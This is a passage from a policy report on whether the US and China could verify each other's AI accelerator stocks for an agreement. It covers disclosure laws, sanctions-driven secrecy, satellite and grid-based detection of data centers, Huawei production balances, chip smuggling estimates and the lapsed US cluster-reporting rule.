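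Smaller designers have disclosed more. KrASIA lists two that began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026. Biren had half-year revenue of only 58.9 million yuan, about $8 million, and Iluvatar CoreX had 324 million yuan. According to its prospectus, Iluvatar had also delivered more than 52,000 accelerators by the middle of 2025. Investors in a company that makes its money selling chips want to know how many it sells. Google's TPUs are a cost, and its investors care more about advertising and cloud revenue.

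Stock listings will therefore reveal more about the chips Chinese companies sell than about who is running them. They also won't cover Huawei, the largest producer, unless it changes its ownership.

### What Chinese law lets a company tell foreigners

Several Chinese laws apply to what companies disclose about their chips, and they have different effects. Secrecy law is broad, and foreigners often assume that it forbids companies to discuss their chips.

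China's State Secrets Law covers matters that have "a vital bearing on national security and interests" and that the authorities have identified through a legal procedure, according to LexisNexis China's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Its categories include economic development and science and technology, so officials could classify a chip count. A number is not secret just because it is sensitive, but outsiders may have no way to learn whether officials have classified it.

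China's revised state secrets law, which took effect in May 2024, added a looser category, "work secrets", for information that falls short of a state secret but whose release would do some harm (NPC Observer, *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) suggests that this category could cover the findings of ordinary commercial research and may lead companies to censor themselves. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* instead attributes the vague wording to a drafting habit that leaves room for later rules, and reads the provision as mainly concerning government staff. The second reading fits a company's own production figures better, but a government agency could treat its order for 20,000 Ascend chips as its own work secret and expect Huawei to keep it.

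Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021) forbids companies to give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan, which is trivial for Huawei, but the authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licenses. Huawei would therefore need approval to give its sales ledger to US export control investigators, although the article does not stop a company from publishing figures in its annual report.

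The same article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or "the principle of equality and reciprocity." Beijing could therefore approve the transfer of chip records under an agreement without changing the law. Negotiators would be wise to name a jointly run secretariat expressly in the agreement, since it is neither a court nor a police force.

Chinese companies that list abroad face further limits on disclosure. Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023) reported that the securities regulator, the state secrets administration and other agencies had issued new confidentiality rules, which took effect on March 31, 2023. The rules cover listings that would require a company to disclose state secrets, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Provisions on Strengthening Confidentiality and Archives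 Administration*. Hong Kong counts as overseas under the rules, so they apply to T-Head's prospectus.

The Counterespionage Law affects people who seek information more than companies that publish it. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage to include stealing, spying out, or illegally buying or providing not only state secrets but also any other document or data "related to national security or interests." The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that almost anything could qualify because the law does not define those terms. The agency is not a neutral source, but the worry is reasonable. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided several consulting firms, including Capvision, which put investors in touch with industry insiders. Analysts who estimate chip output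 depend on conversations with such insiders.

Cambricon, Alibaba and Iluvatar have all published chip numbers while operating under these laws. The laws evidently do not forbid all chip counts, and they cannot by themselves explain why Huawei discloses less than Cambricon. Officials may hold Huawei to a stricter standard because of its size or government customers, but no public document shows that they do. The laws better explain the shortage of independent evidence about Chinese fleets, since they make employees, suppliers and consultants afraid to talk.

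### How much the state controls

People often cite three kinds of tie to the state in place of proof that Beijing runs a company, and the most visible is funding. The national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. A fund that buys a large stake gets votes and often a board seat, and it can push a company toward products the government wants. But a large stake doesn't prove that the fund decides which customers receive the chips.

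A party committee is weaker evidence of state ties, and having one does not distinguish Huawei from thousands of other firms. Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and party rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. Foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries have party organizations too. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but in a private one it has no such formal right.

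Special management shares, often called golden shares, give a government body a small stake, usually 1 percent, with a board seat or a veto. State entities took such stakes in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and in an Alibaba media unit in 2023. The known cases mostly concern control of news and video, so they are poor evidence about data centers.

Beijing can also steer companies in which it holds no shares. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (September 2025) reports that Beijing had blocked or discouraged the use of Nvidia's chips on security grounds. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the preceding quarter. Chinese technology companies badly wanted accelerators, so official pressure that kept them from buying is better evidence of state power than share ownership.

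The most specific evidence of where Huawei's own chips go also comes from Bloomberg. People familiar with the matter said that Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025, and that it had reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud unit and "potentially some state-linked projects."

The reserved chips are equivalent to about 77,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 38 days if Huawei used them all. A fleet declaration would have to account for them, but sales records might not show them, because a company doesn't have to invoice an outside customer for chips it keeps.

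The report is weaker evidence than it may seem, however. Its sources were anonymous, its whole claim about the state is qualified by "potentially", and nobody gave a split between the cloud unit and anything else. Keeping chips for internal use also doesn't by itself suggest a secret government program, since Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centers.

### Whether sanctions taught companies to hide

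In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before selling American technology to listed companies. Huawei began selling the original Ascend 910 that August, so there is no record from before the sanctions to show whether it would have disclosed more about the chip without them. But even before the sanctions, Huawei was privately held and published no unit figures for its other chips, so the sanctions cannot be the only reason it discloses so little.

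US export controls added a strong motive to disclose less. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of the TSMC silicon and foreign memory that its Ascend chips needed. Each Ascend 910C contains two large silicon dies, so if Huawei published a count of its chips by model and supplier, US investigators could work out how much silicon had evaded the controls and look for the middlemen.

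Huawei still has reason to conceal where some of its parts come from, even as China makes more of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. About 430,000 of these would use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and another 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips would make up roughly a third of the year's output.

SMIC's reporting fits this explanation. The company used to break down its revenue by process generation, which showed how much came from its most advanced manufacturing lines. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, with the tightest limits on equipment for advanced chips, and the company later dropped the breakdown. It still reports total wafers, but no longer the detail that US officials would find most useful.

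The United States added Cambricon to its Entity List in December 2022. The company still publishes its output but does not name important customers. Sanctions seem to have made companies more guarded about suppliers, customers and manufacturing methods than about volume. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement that counts chips, though checking that the count is complete would also require supplier records.

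Huawei has recently disclosed more about its plans. In September 2025 it presented a three-year plan for its Ascend chips, which Bloomberg called a break with its tradition of secrecy, and in 2026 it set out a longer roadmap at an engineering conference. Huawei may fear sanctions less, or it may want customers to wait for its next chip instead of buying Nvidia's. The roadmaps include speeds and release dates, but not how many chips Huawei has made or where they are.

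If Chinese chip programs disclose less even partly because they fear sanctions, an honest declaration could amount to admitting export violations. Huawei would be listing accelerators that contain smuggled memory, and the US government prosecutes smugglers. Negotiators could agree that declared information may be used only to check compliance, but the US government would then have to ignore evidence of export violations, and Congress would probably object.

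### The Top500 test

The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Operators enter voluntarily by running a standard benchmark and submitting the result. China competed eagerly for years and then stopped entering its best machines, so the list is useful for testing whether sanctions cause secrecy.

The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* reports that Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology, became the fastest machine on the TOP500 list in 2013. Two years later, the US government stopped Intel from selling chips to upgrade Tianhe-2. In 2021, it blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputer centers.

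China kept entering machines in the supercomputer rankings after the 2015 ban, and in 2016 it took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors. It withdrew later, but accounts of the date differ. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the withdrawal around 2021, after the blacklistings. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) and The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* both give 2023. The research centers probably held back their best machines first, and other operators stopped later. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* (2022) supports the earlier date for the research centers. An unnamed Chinese scientist told the newspaper that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations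 with the United States.

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helped found the Top500 list, has given the fullest account of the motive for disclosing less. Ling reported his view that China might already be running three next-generation machines, and that holding first place could provoke Washington into further restrictions. Asia Financial relays similar remarks he made to the Wall Street Journal. Dongarra knows the Chinese centers well, but much of the press coverage relies on him, so many of the articles are not independent evidence.

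The Chinese supercomputing centers were avoiding publicity more than hiding their capability. In 2023 China published its own Top 100 list, and Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* noted that it contained no exascale machine, meaning one that performs at least 10^18 calculations a second. Yet Chinese scientists had described work on two such machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, in papers for an international prize. Specialists, and presumably US intelligence, could read those papers.

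In June 2026 China returned with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 × 10^18 calculations a second. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) describes it as one of five publicly verified exascale machines, and it kept first place in November. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors and no foreign accelerators, and Tom's Hardware says its builders reportedly took no public money. Washington therefore had fewer ways to punish them. The builders still have not said who made the processors or by what process. Analysts suspect that Huawei designed them and SMIC manufactured them, and both companies are under sanctions. If they are right, the builders published a prestigious result while withholding names that could cause them trouble.

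The case supports the sanctions explanation, but it does not separate the effect of sanctions from that of state control. Dongarra said Chinese researchers had told him they were not permitted to submit. American restrictions were the reason for the silence, and someone with authority over the centers enforced it. Addison Snell, a supercomputing analyst, told Reuters that China's wish for recognition surprised him more than the machine's speed. If officials can end secrecy when it suits them, they could also permit disclosure under an agreement.

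Absence from the TOP500 list proves little on its own. Reuters points out that most American cloud companies do not enter either, though they face no threat of foreign sanctions. One expert estimates that LineShine would not make the top five if they did. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the November list has 163 US systems and 18 Chinese ones. These counts reveal almost nothing about either country's AI chips. LineShine came only fourth on a test that resembles AI training, with less than half the speed of El Capitan, the US government machine it had displaced. LineShine, China's most public computer, is therefore a poor guide to the fleet that an AI agreement would cover.

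### The same questions for the United States

Publicly listed American companies also keep secrets. US securities law requires them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, including revenue, debts, large purchase commitments and serious risks, but they can usually comply without saying how many accelerators they own. Fraud rules punish false statements but do not require companies to disclose this number.

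A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule also keeps classified information out of company filings, much as China's rules for overseas listings do. The omitted information could be substantial, since Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified computing to the US government.

In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At the ratio of chips to power that CoreWeave reported for 2024, this capacity would run about 900,000 GPUs, not far below Epoch's total for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The capacity will serve both classified and unclassified work, but Amazon did not say how much will go to each. A Chinese official would want to know this before accepting any American declaration as complete.

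Commercial secrecy starts before a data center opens. Developers often buy land through companies with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements about the future owner, power supply or water demand. In The Dalles, Oregon, the city went to court in 2021 to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used. The city gave up the following year, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of its water supply.

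The two systems differ most in the remedies they give outsiders. The Oregon newspaper could demand public records, defend its request in court and print the answer. A reporter in Inner Mongolia asking the same questions about a Huawei site would have no comparable remedy and might face a state security investigation. Nondisclosure agreements delay outsiders in the United States, but they bind only the people who sign them. American courts and newspapers have much less power over the hyperscalers' classified cloud regions.

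In August 2025 the US government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which makes Intel state-linked by the definition applied to Chinese programs. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake hardly proves that officials control Intel's output. By the same standard, proving that Beijing runs a Chinese chip company requires evidence of control beyond state investment.

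## What can satellites and other intelligence establish without cooperation?

Because companies on both sides withhold chip counts, each government would also rely on its own tools for monitoring the other. These tools, which arms control treaties call national technical means, include satellites and signals intelligence and don't require the other country's permission. Outsiders do not know how well American and Chinese agencies can find AI chips, but researchers using public sources have shown what satellite images, electricity use, factory inputs and trade records can reveal, and roughly the limits of each.

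### Satellite images and the 10-megawatt limit

Analysts look for a data center's power and cooling equipment because satellites cannot see the chips inside. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data center has rows of chillers or clusters of cooling towers. It also has substations and backup generators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to recognize these features in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Analysts can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they remove, and infer the site's power and likely number of chips.

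Estimating power from cooling equipment, and then chips from power, adds error at each step. For xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied a total power of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. The step from power to chips adds more error. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that one Alibaba site in northern China has 169 megawatts of computing equipment but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it probably runs Nvidia's slowed-down H20s. For a campus of the Chinese operator VNET, Epoch AI estimates 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents. If Zhangbei had the same mix of chips as the VNET campus, it would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents, three times the estimate. Analysts therefore need a source other than the power estimate to identify the chip model.

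Satellite images reveal much more about construction progress than about whether a finished building is in use. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed to an image from less than three weeks earlier in which the foundations were still unfinished. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. They are therefore more useful for checking whether a declared site is as described than whether all sites have been declared.

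Satellites can also miss smaller data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that they reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody is trying to hide them. A building with 10,000 H100s can be only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and an entire installation of 100 fits in a shipping container.

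The evidence for the exact figure is thin. It comes mainly from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge relying on this single public analysis and say intelligence agencies may do better. If a state conceals sites on purpose, however, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

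The threshold in the agreement determines whether this limit is good enough. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine or ten months for a training run of 10^26 operations and about eight years for one of 10^27. A site with 100,000 would need one month for the smaller run and nearly ten months for the larger. Satellites could therefore support a high threshold much better than a low one.

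The 10-megawatt detection limit also affects the two countries differently, because the same power supports different amounts of computing. At the ratios Epoch estimates for VNET and Zhangbei, a 10-megawatt site in China would hold only about 5,600 or 1,900 H100-equivalents. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that Nvidia's newer servers need roughly 30 to 40 percent less power than H100 servers for the same computing power, so a 10-megawatt American site could hold around 15,000. Chinese clusters therefore become visible at lower levels of computing power than American ones, which gives Washington a modest advantage as long as Chinese data centers use less efficient chips.

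### How much of China is on the map

Epoch AI maintains the largest public catalog of AI data centers. It began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of the world's stock at the time. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the catalog covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power.

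Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's catalog are Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Epoch's estimates for the three, Zhangbei, the VNET campus and Huawei's Horinger site, add up to 236,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of the computing power Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, but less than 3 percent of the total in the catalog.

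Satellites pass over both countries, so the difference lies mostly in the leads analysts have on where to look. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through imagery, company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media and earlier research. It then studies images of each site together with any permits and company disclosures, which are far more plentiful for American sites.

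Chinese sources offer some leads. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, nearly as many as Epoch's worldwide catalog contains. According to the local statistics bureau, data services there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 0.9 gigawatts. If all that power fed AI accelerators at the ratios Epoch estimates for Zhangbei and VNET, the city would have between 170,000 and 510,000 H100-equivalents. The true number is lower, because the electricity also runs cooling systems and ordinary servers. Still, the local statistics would give an American analyst reason to examine Ulanqab closely.

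An intelligence agency can photograph a whole province repeatedly, so it probably has a much better map of China than Epoch does. Chinese agencies can photograph the United States in the same way, using American permits and company filings to choose which sites to look at. The bureau in Ulanqab could stop publishing its figures at any time.

### Power grids can reveal much smaller sites, if the host state helps

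Developers can split a training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. One draft treaty would let sites with up to 16 H100s go unregistered, and Parshall examines whether electricity records would reveal a site of that size. The 16 chips, housed in two servers, draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. That is as much as 20 American homes use on average, so Parshall concludes that such a site could not run on an ordinary residential connection.

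Such a site would stand out among businesses because its power demand is so steady. Most companies use much less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 metered buildings, Parshall found only six that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and had nearly constant demand in a typical month. Inspectors could visit such buildings one by one.

Utilities already search for hidden loads of this kind. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and about 9,000 measuring points on its lines. It could then estimate where electricity was disappearing by comparing the power entering a neighborhood with the power its customers paid for. Theft fell by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts,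 about as much as 16 chips.

The precedent is weaker than this summary makes it look. According to Parshall's appendix, which AI largely wrote, the theft began to decline in 2012, but BC Hydro only started adding line measurements to its search in late 2014. Smart meters and other checks probably account for most of the early progress. If cooling and ventilation are included, the growers' sites were also fewer and two or three times as large. And comparing supply with bills reveals only electricity that nobody pays for. A training site with a normal account would have to be detected from its own meter readings.

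A small site that shares a meter with a much larger business might not stand out. For these cases Parshall relies on random inspections and counts about 235,000 places in the United States that use enough power for a 16-chip site to go unnoticed. A run of 10^26 operations spread over two years would need about 130 such sites. If inspectors visited 2.3 percent of the possible locations during that time, or about 2,700 a year, the chance that they would miss all 130 sites would be 0.977^130, or about 5 percent.

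| Size of training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year, if inspectors know the sites are this small | Visits a year, if they do not know the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency conducts about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If half of those visits failed, catching a run spread over many sites would take twice as many inspections. Parshall also assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would need about twice as many chips, so catching it would take about half as many inspections.

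Parshall uses American data on buildings and meters, and limits the conclusions to domestic monitoring in which the inspector trusts the measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten list power monitoring as a method that requires utilities to cooperate. Neither Washington nor Beijing can read the other country's meters without its government's help, and a government that was hiding a cluster would not provide honest readings.

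Grid monitoring could instead help each government find companies that break the rules at home. China tried something like this in 2021, when it banned cryptocurrency mining, which also runs large numbers of chips day and night. The central government ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use, and in Sichuan province the state grid company identified 26 projects for closure. In Jiangsu, the authorities used network traffic instead of power data and found 4,502 internet addresses linked to mining. The state controlled its grid and strongly wanted the ban to succeed, but it still missed a great deal. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China had 22 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining that September.

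Beijing could probably organize a search for AI chips faster than Washington, because a few state-owned companies run China's grid while thousands of utilities serve the United States. American privacy law would also slow the collection of meter data, though Parshall notes that businesses have weaker protection than households.

### People and intercepted communications

Intelligence agencies also recruit informants and intercept communications. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site agencies could find this way, because that depends on secret capabilities. They expect small facilities to leave fewer traces because fewer people work there, but a large training run split among many small sites needs a large staff in total. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site would need a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might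 also notice the equipment.

Relying on insiders probably favors Beijing, since China's secrecy and espionage laws discourage people there from talking. Washington would have to recruit its own informants in China, which takes time and puts them in danger. It might also be unable to use what they told it, because accusing Beijing in front of other governments would require evidence that could expose the source.

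### What Huawei could build from its parts

A material balance compares what a factory's inputs allow with what its owner has declared. Nuclear inspectors do this with uranium. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the two inputs to watch are dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to them. Each 910C contains two dies and eight stacks. The largest number that Huawei can build is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

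maximum output = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose Huawei has 1.6 million usable dies for 2026, enough for 800,000 chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million memory stacks that year, enough for only 250,000 chips. Memory would therefore limit production, leaving 1.1 million dies unused. The 250,000 chips would equal about 190,000 H100s.

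Huawei has so many spare dies that any memory analysts have missed would let it build more chips. One million extra memory stacks would allow 125,000 more 910Cs, or about 96,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. With 4.4 million extra stacks, Huawei could build 800,000 chips in total before running out of dies.

Huawei did have a stockpile. Patel and colleagues calculate that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between the US announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million went to Huawei and subtracts what Huawei must have used for the chips it made through 2025, allowing for losses in assembly. That leaves about 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

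This remainder is very sensitive to the assumed 80 percent. If Huawei received 90 percent of the foreign stacks, it could build 410,000 more chips, and if it received 70 percent, only 150,000. Like inspectors at big nuclear plants, analysts are subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so a modest error in either causes a large error in the result.

More recent estimates show that the 2025 inputs also missed a change of design. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million agrees with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans and breaks down like this:

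| Ascend model | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, more common memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stacks from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese-made stacks | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign stacks smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these chips, the 950PRs, need no high-bandwidth memory, because Huawei designed them for the part of answering a user's question that depends least on fast memory. The 950DT uses only four stacks. The 240,000 chips in the third row are close to the original 250,000 by coincidence and do not confirm it. They imply a supply of only about a million domestic stacks, half of what Patel and colleagues forecast, but each chip also needs half as many.

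Altogether, the 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, more than four times the limit given by the simple calculation. An inspector relying on that calculation would have rejected a truthful declaration from Huawei or, worse, accepted one that left out most of its chips. A material balance gives a ceiling only if the chip design and starting stock are known. An agreement would need the design and stock on record before the first count, and Huawei would have to report design changes.

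Beijing could draw up a similar balance for American chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and that only three companies, two of them Korean, make high-bandwidth memory at the necessary scale. All four companies are publicly listed and publish accounts. But as with the fleet totals, the volumes are so large that an error of a few percent would exceed Huawei's entire output.

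### How late the TSMC dies came to light

TSMC made most of the dies in Huawei's chips, although US export rules barred it from making them for Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of silicon wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

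The public learned of this in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, but Huawei already had its stockpile. With enough memory, Huawei could turn 2.9 million dies into up to 1.45 million 910Cs, equal to about 1.1 million H100s, which is as much computing power as Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. No outside analyst had noticed an order of this size, even though TSMC is closely watched and in a friendly jurisdiction, and the United States was trying to prevent this kind of sale. US intelligence may have known earlier, but if so, it did not stop the deliveries.

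The discovery came too late for export control, but it would have been much more useful for an agreement that counts chips. Huawei still had to package the dies and attach memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped only about 500,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them older 910Bs that use one die each. Most of the dies became accelerators in 2025 or later, so an inspector who learned of the stockpile in October 2024 would have had months to ask where it was.

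This kind of tracing is likely to become harder. Investigators could trace the dies in this case because a foreign company had made them and kept records. SMIC now makes a growing share of Huawei's dies, and CXMT is replacing Samsung as a memory supplier. A physical examination of an Ascend chip can still show who made its parts, but neither SMIC nor CXMT would report a suspicious order to Washington.

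### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers have also brought finished Nvidia chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power, and the upper end would be more than half.

The researchers estimated the number in two ways. First, they added up the chips mentioned in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find the servers for only about 86,000 of them.

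They then reduced the total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the increase, they guessed that 25 percent of smuggling is discovered, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they consider anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. This method gives a median of 530,000.

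The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers journalists had found in China by the amount each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000. The two methods agree fairly well, but both rely on some of the same news reports, and each range is so wide that agreement was likely.

Searches of open records alone reveal very little. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement notices and Southeast Asian trade data and identified 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutions, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, and the Supermicro case alone involves almost 200 times as much money as those shipments.

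Smuggling creates uncertainty mainly about China's fleet, since American companies can buy Nvidia's chips openly. The range of estimates spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch attributes to all Chinese companies from legal purchases and Huawei's production combined. Beijing may not have a much better estimate. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so sellers have no reason to report to the police, and buyers have good reason to avoid attention from abroad.

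### An upper bound on hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate how many chips could be hidden worldwide. They start with Epoch's total of 20.2 million chips and subtract the 15.7 million that Epoch traced to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to China and 3.36 million to various other owners. They judge that much of this remainder could be traced with more work, which leaves "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for.

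They write "chips" but almost certainly mean H100-equivalents, since both the total and the Chinese share match Epoch's figures in that unit for the end of 2025. The distinction matters to an inspector counting physical chips, because one million H100-equivalents could be about 440,000 Nvidia B200s or 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs.

The bound is uncertain for other reasons too. Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate how much of the 4.5 million is traceable. Epoch's mistake over Oracle's chips was about as large as the whole bound. The total also omits several chip lines. It probably includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone, but lists them under the wrong owner or no owner.

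Satellites make the bound more useful because they can reveal large sites. A single site with a million H100s would need about a gigawatt of power, a hundred times the minimum at which satellites reliably detect data centers. Neither country could expect to keep such a site secret for long. If the same chips were divided among a hundred sites, each would be near that minimum, and analysts might not identify them all from satellite images. If the owner could link the sites efficiently, the chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about a month.

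If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips would not have to grow, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the parties would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement took effect. At the rate the world's AI computing power is growing, a million untracked chips from 2025 would soon be a small share of the total, but they would still be enough to exceed a fixed threshold for as long as they worked. Koopmanschap and Barten also give their bound only for the whole world and do not divide it between the United States, China and other countries.

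## Can a state credibly declare its companies' chips?

Intelligence can be used to estimate roughly how many chips a country might be hiding, but a list of who holds them would have to come from the governments. For such a declaration to be useful, a government must be able to find out what chips its companies hold and compel them to report it, and the other side needs some reason to believe the result. The United States has dropped its only rule for this purpose. China already registers computing centers in some detail but would have more trouble convincing the other side.

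### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect two sets of reports. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. This second duty is the closest the United States has come to a fleet declaration.

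It applied only to clusters above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many if a company had to count 8-bit operations. A company with a million H100s in separate clusters of 40,000 would have had nothing to report. Of the three Chinese sites that Epoch AI has mapped, only the VNET campus would have exceeded the 16-bit threshold.

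Commerce sent the companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require companies to report every quarter, include their plans for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours of work a year. But the draft was vaguer about chips than the order. It listed topics that the follow-up questions had to address, including training runs and safety tests. The list did not include the location and size of clusters, though officials could have added them.

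The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand companies' records and inspect their premises to assess the country's industrial base. The act forbids officials to disclose what they collect unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. Unless Congress changed the law, a president would have to make that finding before sending Google's figures to Beijing or to a joint secretariat.

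President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), this immediately halted the requirements on AI developers. In a second order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. Commerce never issued the final reporting rule.

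A new president ended the reporting duty with a signature after less than 15 months. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for an act of Congress before relying on American declarations.

### What Washington can find out now

As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require American companies in general to report how many AI accelerators they hold. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, which concerns intimate images published without consent. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The June 2026 executive order gives agencies early access to some new models, but companies take part voluntarily and the order does not cover chip inventories.

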